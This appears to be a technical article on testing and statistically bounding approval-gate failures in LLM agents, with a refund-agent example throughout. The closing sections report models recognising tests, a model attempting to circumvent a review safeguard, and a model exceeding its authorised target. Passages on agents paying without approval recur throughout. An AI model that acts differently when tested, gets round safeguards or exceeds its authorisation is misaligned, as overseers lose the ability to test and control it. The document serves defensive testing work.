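- **Tool coverage** is C_tool = |T_used| / |T|, where T is the set of available tools and T_used the set that the agent called.
- **Decision-path coverage** is C_path = |P_obs| / |P_est|, the number of distinct paths observed divided by the estimated number of possible ones.
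- **State-space coverage** is C_state = 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct simplified states observed and λ is the number expected for that type of agent.
- **Boundary coverage** is C_boundary = |B_tested| / |B|, where B is the set of extreme values for the tools' arguments.
- **Model coverage** is C_model = |M_tested| / |M_target|, the share of the language models the agent should support that the tests have used.

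The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures, (C_tool × C_path × C_state × C_boundary × C_model)^(1/5), so it is zero if any measure is zero.

The number of possible paths is usually unknown, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If tests observe d distinct paths, of which f₁ occur exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimate is

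|P_est| ≈ d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose the shop runs 100 test complaints, and all lead to refund drafts. The reviewer approves 98 and rejects two. Then d = 2, f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1, so the estimate is two paths and coverage is 100%, even though no test took the store credit route. The formula can only estimate how many paths similar complaints would reveal. For declared workflows, Bhardwaj also suggests counting the paths in the graph, up to a maximum depth. The refund graph has three paths, so coverage would correctly fall to two thirds.

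A path in *AgentAssay* is a sequence of actions, each with the tool it used, if any. If the harness pauses for approval without a tool call, a refund that skipped review can have the same recorded path as one that somebody approved. Path coverage can reveal a skipped review only if the trace records each review as a step and somebody checks for paths that include a refund but no review.

State coverage could be more useful, because an *AgentAssay* state includes the workflow's current step and variable values. The simplified states would need to keep the approval status. One state in the refund workflow would then be "at issue_credit with no approval", and any test that reached it would expose the gap. However, the formula suits gates poorly. The earlier search of this workflow reached 11 combinations of step and approval status, and with λ = 11, a suite that visited all of them would score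 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. A plain count of 11 out of 11 would be clearer.

Boundary coverage can expose a missing gate if a test proposes the largest possible store credit without approval and then checks the customer's balance. The developers would have to add test values just above and below the shop's $100 limit, because that limit is not a boundary of the tool itself. Tool and model coverage can't reveal a missing gate, since an agent can call every tool with every model without ever proposing a payment that needs approval.

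Bhardwaj also states that suites with higher coverage should, on average, find at least as many faults as those with lower coverage, and cites an experiment as support. But the experiment's reported results are token counts, costs and response times for five models, and tests with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation. *AgentAssay* can calculate coverage from existing traces at no extra cost for model calls. The shop could likewise use its production records to find gates that have never refused anything.

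### Counting refusals

A measure designed for gates would count the gates' refusals. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) describes a measure that comes close to this for rules about which agent may use which tool. It counts a forbidden combination of agent and tool as covered only if a test records an explicit event, such as a blocked call. A test in which the agent never calls the tool doesn't count, because it doesn't show whether the control works.

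A language model wrote requests that might lead agents to make forbidden calls, with up to five attempts per combination. Across ten workflows with 248 forbidden combinations, the agents attempted 23 such calls. In the other 225 cases, they never attempted the forbidden call, so the block was not tested. The agents ran on the small model GPT-4.1-mini, and a different model could attempt more or fewer forbidden calls.

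The developers can test a review gate without persuading a model to misbehave, by replacing the model with a script that always proposes the forbidden call. This matches the assumption in the proofs that the model may propose anything. The shop would write at least one such test for each entry in its inventory of sensitive actions. For `close_complaint`, the script would propose an unapproved goodwill payment of $400. The test would fail because the money would go out, revealing that nobody had written a gate for that payment.

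The same principle applies to written instructions. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) studied agent skills, which are reusable documents that tell agents how to perform certain tasks. It turned each instruction into a rule of the form "when this happens, the agent shall do that". A run covers a rule when the condition occurs, whether or not the agent then complies. Runs on a public benchmark covered an average of 38.66% to 45.51% of the rules, depending on the agent and model. If the shop's skill says to request approval for any payment above $100, a test with a $40 refund doesn't cover that instruction.

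### Unsafe interactions that benchmarks miss

A list of refusal tests can only include situations somebody thought of. Publicly available safety benchmarks have the same limitation, and Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *Who Tests the Testers?*. Their system, SafeAudit, uses a language model to generate plausible chains of tool calls and ways each could go wrong. For instance, a search may return several matching customers and the agent may pick one without asking. SafeAudit then turns each idea into test cases with different users and circumstances.

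To check whether a case is new, SafeAudit derives safety rules from an existing benchmark and reduces them to a compact set. It adds these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and removes each generated case that becomes safe. The uncovered rate is the share of all generated cases that remain unsafe after the last rule is added.

The researchers generated 500 cases for each of 12 environments from three benchmarks. They summarise the uncovered rate as more than 20%, but it ranged from 5.6% to 78.0%. It averaged about 45% for agents using GPT-4o-mini, 30% for those using Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19% for those using Llama 3.1 8B. In a further test on five environments, the rate for GPT-5 ranged from 6.6% to 13.4%. All of these models are now old, so the percentages probably don't describe current agents well.

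The GPT-5 figures are also hard to separate from measurement error. Another language model judged whether each run was safe, with a reported accuracy of 91.5%, so its 8.5% error rate is about as large as the rates it measured.

A remaining unsafe case also doesn't prove that the benchmark lacked a relevant rule, because the rules were only instructions in the prompt, which the agent could ignore. If the shop's prompt says "get approval before paying" and the agent pays anyway, SafeAudit counts the case as uncovered, even though an enforced gate with the same rule would have stopped the payment. The uncovered rate therefore includes both gaps in the benchmark and cases where the agent ignored a rule. The shop may find SafeAudit's generated cases more useful than its percentages, since developers can run the cases against the real gate.

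### Breaking the gate on purpose

Once a gate exists, the most direct way to assess its tests is to remove or weaken it in a copy of the program and see whether any test fails. The copy must use a simulated payment provider, because a broken gate would otherwise let real payments through. For `issue_refund`, the developers could make six mutants:

| Change to the code | Test that detects it |
|---|---|
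| Delete lines 2 and 3 | $150 without approval must not go out |
| Replace the "return" on line 3 with a log entry | $150 without approval must not go out |
| Raise the limit from $100 to $120 | $100.01 without approval must not go out |
| Accept an approval for any amount | $210 with an approval for $120 must not go out |
| Change ">" to ">=" | $100 without approval must go out |
| Refuse every payment above $100 | $150 with a matching approval must go out |

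The original two tests use unapproved refunds of $40 and $150. They cover every line, branch and path but detect only the first two mutants, a mutation score of 33%. If the $150 test doesn't check whether money moved, the score is zero. Adding the other four tests in the table raises the score to 100%.

Two of the mutants make the gate too strict. Without tests that catch them, a gate that refused every payment above $100 would pass. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) recommends choosing a set of lawful requests, such as routine refunds, before changing a guardrail. The changed guardrail must still allow every request in the set, however much it improves elsewhere.

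*AgentAssay*'s mutants would not help here because they alter the prompt, the tools, the model or the context, but none removes a gate or changes the code that controls the order of steps. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) do alter permissions in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*. They made 1,084 mutants of the same ten workflows and compared three simple test suites. One imitates a developer's quick checks, one imitates a task benchmark with up to two tests per agent, and one is a random tenth of all their tests. Because the model's behaviour varies, they ran each test three times and took the majority result.

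| Test suite | Changes in coordination detected | Forbidden calls detected |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's checks | 71.7% | 55.9% |
| Task benchmark | 56.0% | 50.3% |
| Random tenth | 48.8% | 40.1% |

The last column covers 177 mutants in which an agent could successfully make a call that the original workflow forbids. The best of the three suites missed 44% of them. These agents can often finish the user's task with or without the restriction, so a test that checks only the final answer may not detect that the restriction is missing.

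The paper emphasises an even lower result, 19% to 28%, for mutants that remove a restriction. But it also says that the tool in those mutants remains unavailable, because nothing grants the agent permission to use it. These mutants therefore don't reproduce the removal of a working gate, and the figures for forbidden calls are more relevant. A fourth suite, with a test for every permission and handoff, scored 100%, but only because the researchers had excluded any mutant it could not detect.

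Deliberate faults can also test the scripts that audit an agent's records. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes seven altered copies of one valid record, each of which broke a different requirement. The check for that requirement caught each altered copy, and the original record passed. The shop could delete the approval from the record of a $150 refund and confirm that its audit script reports the payment.

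Layered controls can make the result harder to interpret. If the shop deletes the gate from `issue_refund` but a separate commit adapter still blocks the payment, every test may still pass. The shop is safe in that case, but it doesn't know whether its tests would detect a fault in either control alone. It can find out by testing each control with the other replaced by a stand-in that allows everything.

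Mutation testing also can't reveal that a path is missing a gate. A suite can detect every mutant of `issue_refund` while `close_complaint` pays without approval, because `close_complaint` has no gate to remove. Finding that path requires a refusal test based on the inventory, or a search of the code or workflow graph.

### Whether high coverage means good tests

Critics have long argued that coverage is a poor guide to how many faults a test suite will find. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and used mutants to measure how well each suite detected faults. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate.

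In the study of ten agents by Xiong and colleagues, the figures for individual agents support the critics more than the overall correlation does. Kimi Code's line coverage is 36 percentage points higher than OpenClaw's, but its mutation score is only 18 points higher. Across all ten agents, the correlation between line coverage and mutation score is about 0.97, but differences in suite size could explain part of it. GPT Researcher has 47 tests, for example, and OpenClaw has 2,352. Some correlation is also automatic, because tests can't detect an error in code that they never run.

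Some evidence suggests that coverage is more useful when it measures something closer to the program's purpose. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon and Chenouard (2026) studied code that a language model had generated from a written task description, and measured how much of that description the tests exercised. Using this measure to guide test generation uncovered over 30% more faults than using ordinary code coverage. Because the study concerned generated programs, it only indirectly supports applying the idea to approval rules.

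The objection applies mainly to treating high coverage as evidence of good tests. Low coverage is much easier to interpret. If no test has ever made a gate refuse an action, deleting the gate won't change the result of any tested action, and a suite that checks only results will still pass. This inference doesn't depend on a statistical correlation. A coverage percentage for the whole program hides the untested gate, because the refund gate's two lines hardly affect the total for a harness with 100,000 lines.

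The shop could instead keep a table with a row for each sensitive action and each way of reaching it. The results might look like this:

| Action and route | Result of an unapproved $150 payment | Result of removing the gate in a copy |
|---|---|---|
| issue_refund, ordinary complaint | Refused | A test fails |
| issue_refund, retry after a timeout | Not tested | No test fails |
| issue_credit, ordinary complaint | Paid | No gate to remove |

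The retry needs a new test and the store credit route needs a gate, but a report of "67% of payment routes tested" would not show either need.

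## Estimating the chance of an unguarded run

A refusal test can show that one route to a payment has no gate, but not how often real complaints will take that route. If the refund agent handles 50,000 complaints a month, a gap reached in one run in 10,000 would let through about five unapproved payments a month, and a gap reached in one run in ten would let through 5,000. To estimate the rate, the shop has to run the agent many times, check each run for unapproved payments, and work out what the count implies for runs it has not seen.

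### Why the same complaint takes different paths

The most familiar cause is sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model has a 2% chance of choosing store credit, about 1,000 of the 50,000 complaints will take that route.

Developers can turn sampling off by setting the temperature to zero, so that the server always picks the most probable token. They can also fix the seed, the number that determines the random choices. Neither setting guarantees the same output every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post on Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* blog, Horace He and colleagues sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged.

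The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several customers' requests in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. This shifts the probabilities slightly, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the shop doesn't control. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes the post's observation that servers without graphics chips have the same problem. When He and colleagues used routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

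| Source of variation | Example in the shop | Does a fixed seed remove it? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model happens to pick credit | Yes, if the probabilities stay the same | A fixed seed or zero temperature |
| Batching | A busy server rounds differently | No | Routines that ignore batch size |
| Model updates | The provider replaces the model behind the same name | No | A pinned model version |
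| Accumulated context | The agent's memory holds an earlier complaint | No | The same starting context |
| Changing environment | The payment provider times out | No | Recorded or simulated responses |

A small difference early in a run can change every later tool call without changing the outcome. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) cites studies in which repeated agent runs diverged early but did not necessarily end differently. The paper suggests comparing runs only by the properties that later steps use. For the shop, two runs would be equivalent if they made the same payments with the same approvals, even if the agent worded its messages differently.

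A more rigid workflow doesn't reliably make runs repeatable either. Mandl and colleagues describe an experiment in which restricting an agent to fixed states and forcing its choice of tools had mixed effects. Only adding a check of the agent's plan before any tool call removed the remaining variation in most configurations.

To estimate the chance of an unguarded run, the shop needs its test runs to vary as much as production runs do. If it held every source in the table fixed and ran one complaint 3,000 times, it would get the same run each time, which amounts to one observation.

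### Deciding which runs count as failures

Nobody can check thousands of runs by hand, and a language model that judges them makes mistakes of its own. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, present a language for rules that an ordinary program can check against recorded runs. It extends temporal logic with variables for values that appear in the trace, such as order numbers and amounts. Each step of a trace is a record cᵢ = (nᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, i), which contains the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position. The shop's rule could read:

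for every payment cᵢ above $100, there is an approval cⱼ with j < i for the same order and amount

The program lists the payments in the trace, substitutes each order and amount into the rule, and searches the earlier steps for a match. It always gives the same verdict on the same trace. The shop would need another rule about the number of approvals to stop one approval from covering two payments.

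AgentLTL can also combine weighted rules into a compliance score:

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

This weighted scoring is useful for training a model but misleading for counting unguarded runs. In one of the published examples, the weights add up to 46.5. If an approval rule had a weight of 5 and a run broke only that rule, the run would score 89% even though money had gone out without approval. The shop should count verdicts on the approval rule alone.

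The final answer is an even worse guide. On a benchmark of 12 workflow patterns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its tool calls.

A run can also pass because the rule had nothing to check. Elkoussy and Perez required every name and number in an answer to appear in some tool's output, and agents satisfied this rule by refusing to answer. Similarly, a refund run that pays nobody satisfies the approval rule, so the shop should report how many test runs included a payment above $100.

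The verdict also depends on what the harness logs. AgentLTL reads tool calls, so the harness has to log each review as a tool call. If a retry routine makes a payment without logging it, the trace shows no violation, and the shop can find the payment only by comparing its traces with the payment provider's statement. If the check detects only a share s of unguarded runs, the shop has to divide its upper bound on the rate of detected runs by s to get an upper bound on the rate of all unguarded runs.

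### What zero failures show

Suppose the shop performs n test runs and finds no unguarded ones. If each run independently has a probability p of being unguarded, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 ⇒ p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. For 3,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 3,000 runs would all be clean less than 5% of the time.

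At 50,000 runs a month, a rate of 0.1% means about 50 unguarded runs. The shop would need about 150,000 clean test runs to lower the bound to one a month, and about 2.9 million to be 95% confident that the chance of any unguarded run in a month is below 5%.

A published zero therefore means little without the number of runs. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra made no attempts to circumvent Auto-Review, a safeguard in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, compared with 5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also mentions a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the zero came from 54,000 independent tasks, the upper bound on the rate would be about 0.006%, but if it came from 100, the bound would be 3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the Auto-Review test separately from the simulation, so the 54,000 figure may not apply to the zero.

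If a test run fails and the developers repair the fault, they have to start a new count, because the earlier runs tested different code. They also can't keep repeating an unchanged test until a batch has no failures. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, one batch of 3,000 runs has a 5% chance of containing no failures, but the chance that at least one of ten such batches contains none is about 40%.

### Correlated runs and changed inputs

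The bound assumes independent runs, but many test suites violate that assumption. In the AgentLTL benchmark, each model's 360 runs per setting came from the same 12 templates. If all 360 runs were independent and clean, the bound would be 0.8%. But if the template alone determined whether a run failed, they would provide only as much evidence as 12 independent runs, and the bound would be 22%.

Survey statisticians have a formula for intermediate cases. Let m be the number of runs per complaint and ρ the correlation between the results of two runs of the same complaint. The effective number of independent runs is roughly

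n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the shop's 3,000 clean runs come from 100 complaints, each run 30 times:

| Correlation ρ | Effective runs | Bound on the rate | Unguarded runs a month at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.39% | 194 |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% | 768 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% | 1,476 |

The shop can't estimate ρ from clean runs, because they all have the same result. Without other evidence, it should assume the worst case and count distinct complaints instead of runs. Only new complaints would then increase the count, however many times the shop repeats the old ones.

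The test inputs must also resemble the real ones. Suppose the payment provider timed out in 30 of the 3,000 test runs, and all 30 were clean. For runs with a timeout, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. This hardly matters while timeouts affect 1% of runs. But if the provider times out in 20% of runs one month, the tests no longer rule out a rate of 0.2 × 9.5% = 1.9%, or about 950 unguarded runs. That is 19 times the original bound of 0.1%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

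An attacker can cause a much larger shift by choosing the inputs. Once someone finds a complaint that leads to unapproved credit, they can send it every day, so its frequency in the old tests doesn't predict how often it will occur afterward.

### Estimating how much the tests have not seen

Clean runs could all have followed the same few paths. *AgentAssay* estimates the number of possible paths with a formula that ecologists use to account for unseen species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses a related formula to estimate the chance that the next test shows behaviour not seen in earlier tests. In the shop, this is the chance that the next run takes a new path.

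The estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. If f₁ paths have occurred exactly once in n runs, the probability that the next run takes a new path is about

U = f₁ / n

To see why, we can remove one run at random and check whether its path appears among the others. The path is missing exactly when it occurred only once, which is true for a fraction f₁/n of the runs.

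Suppose the 3,000 runs followed 40 different paths, 12 of which occurred once. Then U = 12/3,000 = 0.4%, so about 200 of next month's 50,000 runs will take a path that no test took. If none of the 40 observed paths is unguarded, any unguarded run must be among those 200. For this reason, Böhme's *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats U as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error.

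The zero-failure bound of 0.1% is tighter here, but U has the advantage of measuring the variety of the runs. If the developers add a tool and U rises from 0.4% to 5%, the tests cover much less of the agent's behaviour than before, even if every run is still clean.

U is only an estimate, and its guaranteed accuracy is poor for rare events. *STADS* cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n. For 3,000 runs, this allows a typical error of up to 1/√3,000, or 1.8 percentage points, which is more than four times the estimate. U is usually much more accurate than this. But if every observed path has occurred at least twice, U is zero, which doesn't prove that no other path exists.

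U also depends on how a path is defined. If the definition includes the exact wording of every message, each run is unique and U is 100%. As with path coverage, the definition must include each review and its result, or U no longer bounds the chance of an unguarded run. It should also include each tool call and whether each amount is above the limit.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A clean run doesn't show how likely the model was to do something else. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the "elicitation probability", the chance that a given input produces the unwanted behaviour. For a specific output, this can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the output to occur.

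Most of the risk usually comes from the few inputs with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high these will be in a larger set. They convert each probability pᵢ to a score ψᵢ = −log(−log pᵢ) and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ, the line is

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The highest score to expect among n inputs is the ψ at which S(ψ) = 1/n. If log S(ψ) = aψ + b, that score is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Extreme value theory suggests that such a line will fit many distributions, but doesn't guarantee it.

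For the shop, suppose the riskiest complaint in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unapproved credit, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. −log p falls by a third from the first to the second. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of complaints, the forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest complaint in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

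Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, forecast too low a value 72% of the time. In a smaller test, the researchers estimated each probability by sampling many answers and looking for a keyword, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5.

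They also forecast the chance that at least one of n inputs produces the behaviour, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even if the chance for each input is low. If each of the shop's 50,000 monthly complaints had a one-in-50,000 chance of causing an unapproved payment, the chance of at least one such payment in a month would be 63%. With 1,000 test inputs, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

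The method assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the real ones, and the researchers did not test what happens when the distributions differ. Because the line depends on only ten points, another sample of test inputs can produce a different forecast.

The method is also harder to apply to agents because a run involves many model outputs with tool results in between. The shop would have to estimate each complaint's probability by repeating the run, and 100 repeats can't distinguish a probability of 0.1% from zero. The method also covers only what the model is likely to propose. It could forecast how often the agent will request more than $100 of store credit, but the shop would have to check the code to see whether a gate stops those requests.

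### A learned model of the agent

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded runs to predict whether a run in progress will become unsafe. A domain expert chooses yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. The answers form an abstract state, and ProbGuard counts how often the recorded runs moved from each state to each of the others. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next on 31 of those occasions, so the estimated probability of that step is 31/184, or 16.85%.

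The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. If x(s) is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s, then

x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × x(s′)

where the sum covers every possible next state s′, x is 1 for an unsafe state and x is 0 for a run that has ended safely. ProbGuard solves these equations and intervenes when the probability of staying safe, 1 − x(s), falls below a threshold. It can stop the run or add a warning to the model's prompt.

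The researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini on simulated household tasks:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the model below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs because it stopped most runs from finishing. Warnings worked better for agents that had to be useful, although one run in seven remained unsafe.

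The researchers also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator, whose software doesn't use a language model. It warned of every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. But the longest warning came at the 70% threshold, where ProbGuard also raised false alarms in all the safe scenarios. At the 30% threshold, it raised no false alarms and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead.

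#### The error bound

With enough recorded runs, the learned chain comes with a guarantee. If x̂ is the estimated probability of reaching an unsafe state and x the true one, then

Pr(|x̂ − x| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Wang, Wei and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed to keep the error within ten percentage points (ε = 0.1) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). A guarantee about the driving model's unsafe states requires 185 to 1,016 runs, and a stronger guarantee about the household model requires 530 to 100,000. Their experiments used 30 runs per scenario, so these guarantees don't apply to the results above.

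An error of ten percentage points would also be far too large for the shop. The required number of runs grows with 1/ε², so lowering ε to 0.1 percentage points multiplies it by 10,000, from 185 to about 1.8 million. A batch of 3,000 runs with none unguarded gives a bound of the same size, because ruling out high rates takes fewer runs than measuring an arbitrary rate.

#### Whether the chain remembers enough

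Suppose the refund agent can try another remedy after a reviewer rejects a refund. It chooses unapproved credit 2% of the time at first, but 30% of the time after a rejection. Reviewers reject 10% of refunds. Overall, 5.2% of runs end in unapproved credit, compared with 32% of runs that include a rejection. If the abstract state records only that the agent is choosing a remedy, the first choice and a choice after a rejection share one state, and ProbGuard would estimate a 5.2% risk for both.

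Adding the question "Has a reviewer rejected a refund in this run?" would separate them. The shop can look for missing questions like this by comparing what the agent does next in the same abstract state after different histories. But each new question can double the number of states, so the shop needs more runs to visit them all. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover errors from a poorly chosen abstraction.

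The overall figure in this example was correct because, in complete recordings, runs enter each intermediate state as often as they leave it. A chain built from the raw counts therefore always reproduces the share of recorded runs that were unsafe, which simple counting also gives. The chain is useful for estimating the risk partway through a run, or the effect of a change such as more frequent rejections. Both estimates depend on the Markov property.

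#### States that no run has visited

If no recorded run was unsafe, a chain built from raw counts gives the unsafe state a probability of zero. ProbGuard can avoid this by adding one imaginary observation to every step that the expert considers possible. If nᵢ is the number of steps out of state i, nᵢⱼ the number that led to state j, and kᵢ the number of possible next states, the estimate becomes

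P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Suppose a state has four possible successors, one of which is an unapproved payment, and the runs visited the state 20 times without that payment occurring. The formula gives the payment a probability of 1/24, or 4.2%. After 3,000 visits without the payment, the probability would be 0.03%. The imaginary observation determines both figures, so neither is evidence about the agent. For a state with no visits, the formula gives each of the four successors 25%.

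The published algorithm includes only states that appeared in the recordings, so it would omit a state such as "at issue_credit with no approval" if no test reached it. A search of the workflow graph finds that state without needing any runs. The shop could take the states and possible steps from the graph and use the recordings only to estimate how often each step happens. A step that was never observed would then stay in the model with its own bound.

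### Calculating the probability exactly

For very simple agents, a program can calculate the probability instead of estimating it. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, do this for language models that play small games. In one game, the player crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it, and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The tool describes the current position to the language model, asks for a move, works out every position that could follow, and repeats this for each new position. The model checker Storm then calculates the exact probability of falling into a hole.

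The calculation requires fixed seeds, so that the model always answers the same prompt the same way, and a prompt that contains only the current state. The refund agent fails the second requirement because its prompt includes the whole conversation. The shop could meet it for a single decision by giving the router only a few facts. With five types of complaint, four ranges of amount, two approval statuses and three earlier remedies, there are 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 120 possible prompts, and the shop could run the model on all of them. The result would be exact for that version of the model and that wording of the prompt, provided the server's rounding didn't change. It would also depend on the modelled frequency of each type of complaint.

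The same researchers' *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) keeps the model's randomness. (PCTL is a logic for statements about the probability of events over time.) Their tool builds a tree of possible texts. At each step it follows the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α, or until it has followed k of them. It assigns the remaining probability to a branch it doesn't explore. For the model Gemma, three tokens were enough on average to reach α = 0.9.

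If the tool covers 90% of the probability at each step, it has covered only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the total after ten tokens. If it finds no request for an unapproved payment in that 35%, the true probability of one could still be anywhere from 0 to 65%. To leave less than 0.1% unexplored after 50 tokens, the coverage per step, α, would have to be about 0.99998, and the tree would usually be far too large to explore. The method is good at comparing common outputs, but it discards the improbable ones that matter most for a rare failure.

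### Models that recognise tests

All estimates from test runs assume that the agent behaves the same way in production, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The trade outlet Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found signs that GPT-6 Astra knew it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness limits what its alignment tests show about other situations.

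OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Forkast describes Astra's reasoning as more opaque. If evaluators look for signs of awareness in that reasoning, the measured share may be too low.

The effect on a zero-failure bound is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Let q be the share of test runs that the model recognises, and suppose it always follows the rules in those runs. Only the other (1 − q)n runs provide evidence about production, so the bound becomes

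p ≈ 3 / ((1 − q)n)

With 3,000 clean runs and q = 41.1%, the bound rises from 0.10% to 0.17%, or from 50 to 85 unguarded runs a month. This modest rise assumes that the model recognises tests equally often in ordinary and unusual situations. Tests of a review gate tend to look contrived, because they are designed to get the agent to skip the gate. If the model recognised 27 of the 30 runs with a payment timeout as tests, only three would count, and the bound for timeouts would rise from 9.5% to 63%. If it recognised every test, the shop would have no evidence about the model's behaviour in production.

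A model's awareness that it is being tested also makes improvements harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in one test, without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model may respect limits better, or it may be better at detecting tests. Awareness can also bias results the other way, since a model that believes the money is imaginary may be more willing to skip an approval than it would be with a real customer.

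The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by replaying real complaints, with their original typing errors and order histories, against a simulated payment provider. OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks similarly drew on the company's internal use of Codex. Tests of the gate's code avoid the problem if a script replaces the model, and a worst-case proof about the gate doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

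Production runs provide the most relevant evidence, since their inputs are real and give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. A program can check every trace, so the shop doesn't have to rely on a sample. If it checks all 50,000 runs in a month against the provider's statement and finds no unapproved payment, the upper bound for similar, independent runs is 0.006%, or about three a month. However, any failure this check finds has already cost the shop money.
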